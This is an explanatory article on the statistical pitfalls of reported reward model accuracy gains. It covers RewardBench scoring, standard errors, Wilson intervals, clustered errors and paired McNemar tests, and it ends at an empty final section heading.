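# Statistical pitfalls in reported reward model accuracy gains

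## What reward model accuracy measures and what a reported gain claims

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score meant to track which answers people, or an automatic checker, prefer. Developers of language models rely on these scores for qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or good style. Researchers judge a reward model mostly by its accuracy, the share of test cases in which it gives the better answer the higher score. A paper that introduces a new reward model usually reports a gain in accuracy over earlier ones, often of a few percentage points and sometimes of less than one. The real improvement can be smaller than the reported gain, or there can be none, for reasons that are mostly statistical.

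### Preference pairs and the training loss

Developers use reward models to train language models and to select among their answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers get higher scores. Selection needs no further training. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to the same prompt, for example sixteen, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

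Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The label can come from a human annotator, another language model, or an automatic check such as running a program to see whether it works.

To get from pairs to scores, developers borrow a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, derives the usual training loss from there. Write each strength as the exponential of an unbounded score, $p_i = e^{r_i}$, and divide top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$:

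$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Adding ten to every score leaves that difference unchanged, so a score of 3.2 has no meaning by itself.

Training then looks for the model parameters under which the recorded choices are most probable. For a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, this amounts to making the following quantity small, on average over all training pairs:

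$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the two answers get equal scores, the implied probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 1 point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher. Researchers compute it on a held-out set, meaning pairs that they kept out of training. Random scores give 50%. Accuracy ignores the size of the lead, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 10. Loss, which training minimises, and accuracy, which papers report, can therefore rank two models in opposite orders. For example, on a set of four pairs, model A might score the chosen answer 0.1 higher on three and 0.1 lower on the fourth, for an accuracy of 75%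 and an average loss of 0.67. Model B might score it 3 higher on two pairs and 0.1 lower on the other two, for an accuracy of only 50% but a lower average loss of 0.40.

### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Much of the published evidence comes from two public benchmarks that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and partner institutions built. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, introduced the first, RewardBench, partly because accuracy on the older test sets stalled between 60 and 70% owing to disagreement among annotators. They wanted pairs with a checkable reason why one answer is better, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other. Filtering left 2,985 pairs out of 5,123, in four sections:

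- Chat (358 pairs) mostly sets answers from strong models against answers from weaker ones.
- Chat Hard (456 pairs) consists largely of trick comparisons, in many of which the rejected answer reads well but responds to a slightly different prompt.
- Safety (740 pairs) tests refusals. It includes 250 harmless prompts with alarming words in them, where the chosen answer is the one that helps.
- Reasoning (1,431 pairs) has 984 pairs of correct and buggy code and 447 pairs of correct and faulty mathematical solutions.

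The headline score is an average over sections, so it differs from the share of the 2,985 pairs that a model ranks correctly. Code and mathematics count equally within Reasoning, and a fifth section called Prior Sets, drawn from older preference datasets, has half weight. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the leader in 2024, scored 96.9, 76.8, 92.2 and 97.3 on the four main sections and 74.3 on Prior Sets. Its headline score was (96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 × 74.3) / 4.5 = 89.0, while the four main sections alone average 90.8.

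The top scores on this benchmark are close to the maximum. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, an open eight-billion-parameter reward model from 2025, scored 97.8. The maintainers have frozen the leaderboard, and they warn on its Hugging Face page that many of the top models were trained on contaminated data, meaning data that overlaps with the test.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to the first RewardBench. About 70% of its prompts are previously unreleased questions that people asked chatbots. In five of its six domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the right one must outscore all three, so random scores succeed 25% of the time. ArmoRM scores 89.0 on the first benchmark and 66.5 on the second. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Under its separate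 scoring rule, every right answer should outscore every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the right ones.

The final score is the unweighted mean of the six domain scores, although the domains differ greatly in size. One more correct answer raises the final score by about 0.10 points in Precise Instruction Following, which has 160 prompts, but by only about 0.03 points in Focus. A one-point gain therefore takes ten more correct answers in Precise Instruction Following or thirty in Focus.

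When the benchmark appeared in June 2025, the best score was 77.2, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. By late 2026, published scores had reached 90.7. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that score for Qwen3-235B, a general language model that compares answers against written criteria, or rubrics, and has had no special training as a judge. The best scalar reward model in that paper's comparison, meaning one that outputs only a number, is Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B at 84.1. *Skill-RM* (2026), which appeared four months later, also lists that model as the strongest of its kind, with the same score. The *Open Rubric System* table omits the model's 40M variant, which scores 86.5 and would cut the rubric judge's lead from 6.6 points to 4.2.

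| Domain | Prompts | What sets the right answer apart | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Rubric judge, Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Free of factual errors | 84.6 | 97.0 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | Obeys a checkable constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.2 | 73.5 |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the correct result | 77.6 | 92.0 |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a request that the other answers fulfil | 96.7 | 95.6 |
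| Focus | 495 | Stays on the user's question | 98.4 | 86.8 |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several valid answers | 81.2 | 99.0 |
| Final score | 1,865 | | 84.1 | 90.7 |

The rubric judge is well ahead on the final score and 11.6 points behind in Focus, the largest domain.

### What "A beats B by one point" can mean

In an invented example, a laboratory trains reward model A with a new training procedure, or recipe, and compares it with model B, trained with the standard recipe. Each is a checkpoint, meaning one trained model produced by its recipe. On a public test set of 1,000 pairs, A ranks 810 correctly and B ranks 800. In its paper, the laboratory reports that A beats B by one percentage point.

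The narrowest claim, the score claim, is that one of these two checkpoints got 810 of these 1,000 pairs right and the other got 800. It involves no generalisation, so bad luck in the choice of test pairs cannot make it false. Errors in scoring and reporting can, above all comparing two numbers that were produced differently. This happens easily, because results reported under the name RewardBench 2 do not always cover the same items. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties, which reduces the benchmark to 1,763 prompts, and sets aside another 500 for developing its method. Its scores therefore cover 1,263 prompts, and they are averaged over three runs of the judge. The item-level results in Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* database entry cover 1,824 items. Prompting also matters. Malik and colleagues score each general-purpose language model under two different prompts and publish the better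 result.

Most readers will also take the sentence to mean that A would lead on new pairs of the same kind, which is the new-data claim. Suppose the laboratory collects 50,000 more pairs by the same method, and both models rank 80.2% of them correctly. The score claim is still true, because A ranked 810 of the original 1,000 pairs correctly and the other model ranked 800, but A's lead was specific to those pairs. The new-data claim can be wrong because of chance in a small test set, contamination, or benchmark overfitting, in which repeated tuning to one benchmark produces gains that do not carry over to other data.

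Suppose instead that A scores 81.0% on the 50,000 pairs and B scores 80.0%, so A really is the better checkpoint. The recipe claim, that adopting the new recipe would produce a better reward model, can still be false. Suppose the laboratory trains twenty more models with each recipe, changing only the random seed, and both groups average 80.1%. Then A scored higher by chance, and its recipe is no better than the old one. Variation between training runs can produce this kind of misleading gain. So can configuration search, in which a team tries many seeds, settings or data mixes and keeps the best, particularly if it searches harder for its own method.

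A recipe claim also fails when the two models differ in something other than the recipe. The 6.6-point lead in the table comes from comparing a 235-billion-parameter judge with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. *Open Rubric System* includes a fairer comparison in which both methods start from Qwen3-8B. There, the trained reward model leads the rubric judge on RewardBench 2, 78.2 to 75.1. The rubric judge still leads on the average over four benchmarks, 82.6 to 77.6, so the method may well have merit, but the 6.6-point lead is a poor measure of it.

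Suppose the invented laboratory's recipe claim also holds, and across twenty models each, the new recipe averages 81.0% on fresh pairs and the old one 80.0%. The laboratory then uses these reward models to train chat models, and human raters find the two sets of chat models equally good. The usefulness claim, that a gain in accuracy makes a reward model better at training a policy or selecting answers, has failed. The error is a mismatch between test and use. A policy in training produces answers unlike those in the test set, and the extra pairs that the new recipe gets right may be of a kind that never comes up during training.

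In practice, this last step is fairly reliable for selection but less so for training. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of sixteen answers on seven standard tasks, and the results correlated at 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores. When they trained policies with 17 reward models, benchmark scores identified the poor ones, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to policies of similar quality. Some top scorers did badly because they derived from a different base model than the policy. The researchers advise adopting a high-scoring model's training recipe rather than its checkpoint.

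More accurate judges can even train worse policies. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories, some by writing out their reasoning first and some by giving only a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the reference labels more often at every model size, but the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, as rated by a larger reference model. The experiment cannot show that reasoning is at fault, because the two groups also differed in how they were trained, and the reference is itself a trained model that may err on new stories.

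Papers seldom mark where they move from one claim to another. *Open Rubric System* reports a lead of 5.1 points over the best open scalar model on the four-benchmark average, and infers that rubrics provide "a strictly stronger training signal than monolithic scalar scoring". The accuracy figures alone cannot establish that. The paper also reports training a policy with each kind of reward, and the rubric version averages 71.3 on public evaluations, against 68.4 for the scalar version. That experiment, which uses a single policy model, is the evidence for the claim about training.

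## How far a measured accuracy moves by chance in a small test set

A laboratory that collected its test set again in the same way would get different pairs and a slightly different accuracy. Sampling error is the gap between a measured accuracy and the accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar pairs. Its typical size, the standard error, depends mostly on the number of pairs. On public reward model benchmarks, the standard error is often as large as the gains that papers report.

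### Whether test pairs are a sample of anything

Sampling error requires a population to sample from. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) assumes that a benchmark's questions are a random sample from an infinite, unseen population. The measured accuracy then estimates the quantity of interest, which is the accuracy over that whole population.

Few benchmarks are built entirely by random sampling. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their items, and 7.0% used it exclusively. Another 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data. RewardBench 2 was not randomly sampled either. Malik and colleagues cut about 3,000 candidate prompts to fewer than 1,900 through filters and manual checks. In the Factuality domain, they dropped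 about 30% of the items because GPT-4o and Claude labeled the accuracy of the answers differently. The remaining items are probably easier to judge than the ones they removed.

A more radical objection is that there is no sampling error when evaluators have a result for every item in the set they care about, because those items are the whole population. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a set of recommendations for testing language models that screen research abstracts, takes this view of reviews in which the correct decision on every abstract is known, and calls sampling error there "meaningless".

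The objection holds for claims about the score on the test set, but not for claims about new data. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. A scalar reward model returns the same score every time, so its benchmark accuracy has practically no error. (A judge that writes out its reasoning can still change its verdict from one run to the next.) Generalized accuracy needs a wider interval because it also has to allow for the choice of questions, and NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on the first measure and not on the second. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures,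 with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) likewise treats the fixed set as the right target for comparing models on published problems, and the population as the right target when the problems stand in for a kind of task. Even *LLM4SCREENLIT* keeps confidence intervals for judging whether one model generally performs better than another. Generalized accuracy matters more to most readers, because they want to use a reward model on prompts other than the 1,865 in RewardBench 2.

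Confidence intervals don't correct for curation. A curated benchmark represents only prompts that would have passed its filters, while the prompts users type have passed none. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam that forbids calculators. Its writers pick convenient numbers, so the results predict little about arithmetic with large ones. The standard error is best read as the uncertainty that would remain if the curated prompts represented users' prompts. Even on that generous assumption, a gain much smaller than the standard error has little support. A much larger gain may still fail to carry over to users' prompts.

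### The standard error of one accuracy

Give each pair a result of 1 if the reward model ranks it correctly and 0 if not. If the true accuracy is $p$, the average result is $p$. A correct pair lies $1-p$ above that average and a wrong one lies $p$ below it, so the variance of a single result is $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$. For $n$ independent pairs the variances add up to $np(1-p)$. The accuracy is the sum divided by $n$, which divides the variance by $n^2$. The square root of what is left is the standard error:

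$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In practice the measured accuracy replaces the unknown $p$. By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent results follow a roughly normal distribution, in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. The usual 95% confidence interval is therefore the measured accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Over many repeated samples, about 95% of intervals built this way should contain the true accuracy. The previous section's invented model A, with 810 correct out of 1,000, has a standard error of 1.2 points and an interval from 78.6% to 83.4%, and model B's 80.0% is well inside that interval.

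The table gives standard errors in percentage points. Its intervals use a better formula, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson.

| Pairs | Standard error at 70% | Wilson 95% interval | Standard error at 95% | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 8.7 | 51.5 to 83.7 | 4.1 | 80.3 to 98.9 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 60.4 to 78.1 | 2.2 | 88.8 to 97.8 |
| 300 | 2.6 | 64.6 to 74.9 | 1.3 | 91.9 to 96.9 |
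| 1,000 | 1.4 | 67.1 to 72.8 | 0.7 | 93.5 to 96.2 |
| 3,000 | 0.8 | 68.3 to 71.6 | 0.4 | 94.2 to 95.7 |

The first row matches the size of the smallest subset in the first RewardBench, a group of easy chat questions with 28 pairs. On a subset that small, an accuracy of 70% is barely distinguishable from random guessing. Halving the error requires four times as many pairs.

The simple interval goes wrong near 100%. At 95% on 28 pairs it would run from 86.9% to 103.1%, and a model that got all 28 right would have a standard error of zero and an interval of no width. The fault lies in putting the measured accuracy into the formula, since a lucky run of correct answers then also shrinks the apparent error. Wilson's method tries out every possible true accuracy $p$, computes the standard error from that $p$, and keeps the values for which the measured accuracy $\hat p$ lies within 1.96 standard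 errors. Solving for the two end points, with $z = 1.96$, gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 28 correct out of 28, the Wilson interval runs from 87.9% to 100%. Wilson intervals always stay between 0% and 100%, and when the measured accuracy is close to 100%, they extend further below it than above it.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 test sets of 3 to 100 questions, with true accuracies picked at random between 0 and 100%. They counted how often each kind of confidence interval contained the true accuracy. The usual 95% intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions and less often with fewer. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results thousands of times to see how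 much the average moves, also fell short of 95%. Wilson intervals came close to 95%, as did intervals from a Bayesian method that starts by assuming all accuracies are equally likely.

The simple interval's coverage of 92.5%, instead of the intended 95%, is an average over all possible accuracies. Coverage can be lower at high accuracies, and good reward models score near the top of the older benchmarks. For a model with a true accuracy of 95% and a test set of 100 pairs, the simple interval's coverage under the binomial distribution is 88%, against 97% for Wilson's. With 3,000 pairs, the two intervals are nearly identical.

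There is no fixed minimum number of pairs for the simple method. Miller recommends it for evaluations with a large number of questions and considers the bootstrap unnecessary there. Bowyer and colleagues accept it for thousands of questions but don't name a cutoff, because the right one depends on the case. They also point out that a large benchmark often consists of several small ones that need to be analyzed separately. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrap intervals after simulating evaluations with fewer than 100 items. The paper's accompanying software reports no statistics below 15 items. Wilson's interval takes no extra work and is no worse on large sets, so there is little reason to use the simple one for a single accuracy.

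### The standard error of an average over sections

Headline scores on both versions of RewardBench are averages over sections, so the formula for a single proportion does not apply to them. If the sections contain different prompts, their errors are independent and the variances add. For an unweighted average of $K$ sections with accuracies $p_k$ and sizes $n_k$,

$$\text{SE}_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k}}$$

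With unequal weights, each section's variance is multiplied by the square of its weight.

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, an open reward model from 2024, scored 95.8 on Chat, 91.4 on Chat Hard, 91.9 on Safety and 96.1 on Reasoning in the first RewardBench, for an average of 93.8. The standard errors of the four scores are 1.1, 1.3, 1.0 and 0.6 points, with the last accounting for the equal weight of code and mathematics. The standard error of the average is a quarter of the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 93.8 ± 1.0. The differences that decide top models' places on the leaderboard are a few tenths of a point, well within this margin.

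RewardBench 2 is less precise, partly because its scores are further from 100%. The highest score in the results table that Malik and colleagues published with the benchmark is 77.2, for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Domain | Prompts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Standard error | Share of the final score's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 65.7 | 2.2 | 10% |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | 55.3 | 3.9 | 33% |
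| Math | 183 | 81.1 | 2.9 | 18% |
| Safety | 450 | 90.9 | 1.4 | 4% |
| Focus | 495 | 86.7 | 1.5 | 5% |
| Ties | 102 | 83.4 | 3.7 | 29% |
| Final score | 1,865 | 77.2 | 1.1 | |

The next four models scored 76.7, 76.5, 76.5 and 76.1. The top five are within 1.1 points of each other, which is one standard error of the leader's score. The 95% interval for the leader's score, 75.0 to 79.4, includes the scores of the first eight models in the table. The printed scores alone therefore give no good reason to prefer the first model to the fifth. The models may still differ, and a test that compares them on the same pairs can detect smaller differences than a comparison of their separate intervals can.

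Precise Instruction Following contains 9% of the prompts but produces a third of the variance, because the domain is small, its score is close to 50%, where $p(1-p)$ is largest, and it counts for a sixth of the result. Adding 160 prompts there would lower the standard error of the final score from 1.13 to 1.04 points, while adding them to Focus would leave it at 1.13. Counting every prompt equally would give a standard error of 0.90, so weighting the domains equally loses about as much precision as discarding a third of the benchmark. Equal weighting may still be the right choice, since a developer may care about instruction following as much as about staying on topic. But Gemini ranks first because of its score in this noisy domain. It leads the fourth-placed Claude Opus 4 by 13.4 points there, which adds 2.2 points to the final score, more than its overall lead of 0.7 points.

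The figure for Ties is rough because that score also depends on the gaps between answers' scores, so it is not a plain proportion. If each question earned a mark between 0 and 1 and the domain score were their average, $p(1-p)$ would be an upper limit on the variance, since partial marks spread less than all-or-nothing ones. A more accurate figure would require the results for each question. The conclusion does not depend on this domain, however, since setting the error of Ties to zero only lowers the standard error of the final score to 0.95 points. Scores in other domains can also depart from a plain proportion, but by less. For example, a general language model that rates answers from 1 to 10 gets half credit when it gives the right answer the same rating as one wrong answer.

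### Several pairs from one prompt

All of these formulas assume that pairs are independent, but pairs that share a prompt are not, because a model that misunderstands the prompt will probably get several of them wrong. RewardBench 2 avoids the problem by counting each prompt once. Suppose a researcher instead splits 300 of its prompts into 900 pairs, one for each wrong answer, and a reward model ranks 80% of them correctly. The simple formula gives a standard error of 1.3 points. If the three pairs from each prompt are always right or wrong together, there are only 300 independent observations, and the standard error is 2.3 points.

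Most cases lie between these extremes. For them Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. Write $d_{c,i}$ for the deviation of pair $i$ of prompt $c$, meaning its result (1 or 0) minus the overall accuracy:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i<j} d_{c,i}\,d_{c,j}}$$

The added term multiplies the deviations of every two different pairs from the same prompt and adds up the products. These products are mostly positive when the model tends to get such pairs right or wrong together, which increases the standard error. If the results are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the standard error is about the same as in the simple formula.

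Miller applied both formulas to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. On RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage, it was only 1.10.

The code pairs in the first RewardBench have a similar structure, with 164 programming problems each posed in six programming languages. If results on those six versions are as strongly correlated as results on the translations in MGSM, the standard error of the code score rises by about half, from 0.6 to 1.0 points for a model at 96%. The standard error of the headline score barely changes, because code makes up only an eighth of that score. A paper that claims a gain on code should use the larger standard error.

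Clustering matters most when the problems come from few sources. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studies school mathematics problems made from templates with changeable names and numbers. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. The simple 95% interval was equally wide in both cases, and with ten templates it contained the true score just 51% of the time.

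Survey statisticians predict this loss with the design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of items per source and $\rho$ measures how alike items from one source are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical). The variance grows by that factor and the standard error by its square root. For the templates, $\rho$ was about 0.74, so ten items per template multiply the standard error by about 2.8. Qiu found a typical $\rho$ of only 0.03 on a test of software tasks from twelve code repositories. On that test, drawing 40 tasks from two repositories raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

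Correcting for clusters afterwards works poorly when there are only a few of them. With ten templates, resampling whole templates raised coverage to only 85%, well below 95%, because ten are too few to estimate well how much templates differ. Qiu did better by estimating $\rho$ from separate earlier results and widening the simple interval accordingly, which gave coverage between 93% and 98%. Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered standard errors fail on small sets. In their simulations, only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters explicitly had the right coverage at every size.

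### How often papers give intervals, and how they use them

Of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review stops at 2024 and covers papers that introduce benchmarks, so the rate may differ among papers that introduce reward models. Arawjo still cited the figure in September 2026 as a description of the field. Papers that do report confidence intervals can get them wrong. Miller praises Meta's report on its Llama 3 models for including intervals, but argues that those for reading tests are probably too narrow, because they don't account for questions that share a passage, and that those for scores with partial credit are too wide.

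A paper can also compute correct intervals and draw a conclusion they do not support. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces 2,830 pairs that test whether a reward model prefers the answer suited to a particular user's needs. It gives a 95% Wilson interval for each of six scalar reward models in each of three domains. The intervals are roughly ±3 points, and the paper concludes that the rankings are "statistically robust rather than artifacts of random variation". The accuracies, with their averages added, are as follows.

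| Reward model | Art | Lifestyle | Society | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 66.1 | 71.8 | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 66.7 | 67.2 | 72.0 | 68.6 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 62.4 | 71.0 | 68.0 | 67.1 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 61.0 | 70.6 | 69.4 | 67.0 |
| InternLM2-20B | 63.5 | 67.6 | 67.3 | 66.1 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 48.6 | 58.9 | 55.9 | 54.5 |

Most of these models are no more than 3 points apart, so intervals of ±3 points are too wide to separate them. InternLM2-1.8B is clearly last in every domain. The other five models give thirty comparisons, ten per domain, and the intervals overlap in all but three, which all involve InternLM2-7B's lead in Society. In Lifestyle, only 4.6 points separate first place from fifth. Averaging over the three domains narrows the intervals to about ±1.8 points, but the published intervals still support only a clear last place and a probable first, leaving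 the order from second to fifth open. A test comparing the models on the same pairs might separate some of them.

The same paper contains a discrepancy larger than any of these intervals. To check that style does not drive the results, Ma and colleagues had a language model paraphrase all the answers and listed each reward model's average accuracy before and after. The "before" average for Skywork-V2-8B is 62.0, but the domain scores given earlier average 68.6. The lower figure moves the model from second place to fourth. Sampling error cannot explain a gap between two scores for one model on what should be the same answers. A more likely cause is a difference in how the researchers produced the two sets of numbers, which a confidence interval does not account for.

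Ma and colleagues use the intervals to defend the claim that reward models that rank higher on the benchmark should do better at selecting answers and training policies, but the intervals also don't test that correlation. The rank correlations are 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and each is calculated from six reward models. With only six, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and testing each model on more pairs would not change that threshold.

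## Comparing two reward models on the same pairs

Two reward models can differ in accuracy even when their confidence intervals overlap. Each interval describes the uncertainty in one model's accuracy, but a comparison depends on the uncertainty in the difference between the two accuracies. This uncertainty is usually much smaller when both models rank the same pairs than when they rank different pairs.

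### What overlapping intervals leave open

Suppose two laboratories each test a model, on separate sets of pairs, and both accuracies have the same standard error $s$. Each 95% interval extends $1.96s$ to either side, so the intervals overlap whenever the accuracies are less than $3.92s$ apart. The variances of independent measurements add up, so the difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. A difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if two equally accurate models would produce one at least that large in no more than 5% of repeated samples. Here the difference must be at least $1.96 \times \sqrt{2}\,s \approx 2.77s$. Any difference between $2.77s$ and $3.92s$ is therefore significant even though the intervals overlap. But if intervals of this kind don't overlap, the difference is always significant.

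Testing both models on the same pairs also makes the difference in accuracy depend less on which pairs are in the test set. If the set happens to contain many hard pairs, both accuracies fall and the difference barely changes.

### Discordant pairs and the paired standard error

A pair that both models rank correctly adds one to each total, and a pair that both get wrong adds nothing to either. Only the discordant pairs, which one model gets right and the other gets wrong, affect the difference. Let $b$ be the number that only model A ranks correctly and $c$ the number that only model B does. Score each test pair +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the difference in accuracy, $\Delta = (b-c)/n$. The average squared score is the discordant share, $d = (b+c)/n$. The variance of a single score is the average square minus the square of the average,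 so

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}}$$

In the invented example from the first section, model A ranked 810 of 1,000 pairs correctly and model B ranked 800 correctly. These totals fix $b-c$ at 10, but the strength of the evidence also depends on $b+c$, which could be anywhere from 10 to 390.

| Discordant pairs | Only A right | Only B right | Paired standard error (points) | Exact p-value |
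|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 15 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 314 | 162 | 152 | 1.77 | 0.61 |

The last row shows the expected result if the two models' mistakes were unrelated, and its standard error is the same as for separate test sets. In practice, models tend to make mistakes on the same questions, so Miller calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance.

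A reader who has only the two accuracies cannot tell which row applies. Miller recommends that papers print the difference, its paired standard error and the correlation between the two models' results. The correlation is enough to recover the paired standard error from the separate ones:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B\,\text{Corr}(A,B)}$$

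The counts $b$ and $c$ are even more useful, because they also allow an exact test.

### The exact sign test

If two models are equally accurate, each discordant pair is as likely to favour one as the other, like a fair coin. The sign test asks how often $b+c$ coin flips would split at least as unevenly as the observed counts:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

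When the split is even, $p$ is 1. Quinn McNemar published a quicker version in 1947, which replaces the coin-flip probabilities with a normal curve and compares $z=(b-c)/\sqrt{b+c}$ with 1.96. The sign test described here, which uses the coin-flip probabilities themselves, is also called the exact McNemar test. The two versions can disagree when there are few discordant pairs.

A recent study of language model judges gives an example of this disagreement. Judges that see several answers at once can change their verdict when the order of the answers changes. In *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had each judge assess the same four answers in seven orders, combined the scores and ranks, and picked the answer with the highest total. They compared this with asking the judge once, on 300 items from the Factuality domain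 of RewardBench 2. Each item counts as right or wrong, so the arithmetic for pairs applies unchanged.

| Judge | Asked once | Combined orders | Items gained | Items lost | Exact p | McNemar's normal version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.00% | 91.33% | 21 | 5 | 0.0025 | 0.0017 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.33% | 89.67% | 17 | 7 | 0.064 | 0.041 |

For GPT-5.4, the separate Wilson intervals run from 81.6% to 89.5% and from 87.6% to 94.0%. The intervals overlap, but the paired evidence for a gain is strong.

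The Claude result is significant under the normal approximation but not under the exact test. With 24 discordant items, a split of 18 to 6 has an exact p-value of 0.023 and a split of 17 to 7 has one of 0.064, and no split gives a value in between. The normal approximation replaces this jump with a smooth curve. The exact test keeps the false-positive rate below 5%, but it is stricter than necessary, since the actual rate with 24 discordant items is only 2.3%. Some statisticians therefore prefer the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.043 for 17 to 7.

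One more gained item would also have brought the exact p-value down to 0.043. The evidence for Claude is best read as borderline, whichever side of 0.05 a formula puts the p-value on. Huang and colleagues report the exact value and describe this result as the weaker of the two.

### How the study chose its items and settings

A p-value is valid only if the researchers fixed the method before they saw the test items. Huang and colleagues do not explain how they picked their 300 test items from the domain's 475. They developed the method on a 100-item slice of the same domain and on earlier 50-item slices, and they do not say whether any of these overlap with the final 300. If any do, the team partly fitted the method to its own test items, and the p-values are too small.

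The headline comparison is also uneven. Its figures average three complete runs, so the new method makes 21 calls to the judge for each item, while the baseline makes one. In the single run that the paper logged in full, the gain was 3.33 points for GPT-5.4 and 1.67 points for Claude. Claude's gain is a net five items, which could not have been significant because even a split of five to none has an exact p-value of 0.0625. GPT-5.4's net gain of ten items is significant only if the run had at most 20 discordant items, and the three-run version had 26.

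Two of the paper's checks support the method. In the first, the team asked each judge seven times with the answers in the same order. GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.00% and Claude rose only to 86.67%, so extra calls alone do not explain the single-run gains. In the second, the team tried eight ways of weighting the scores and ranks. All eight beat the baseline for both judges, and the published weights were not the best for either, which is some evidence that the weights were not tuned to these items.

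The paper also pools the two judges' results, giving 38 items gained, 12 lost, and a p-value of 0.0003. This treats the 600 results as independent. If both judges assessed the same 300 items, the results are not independent, and the pooled p-value is probably too small.

### How small a difference a test can detect

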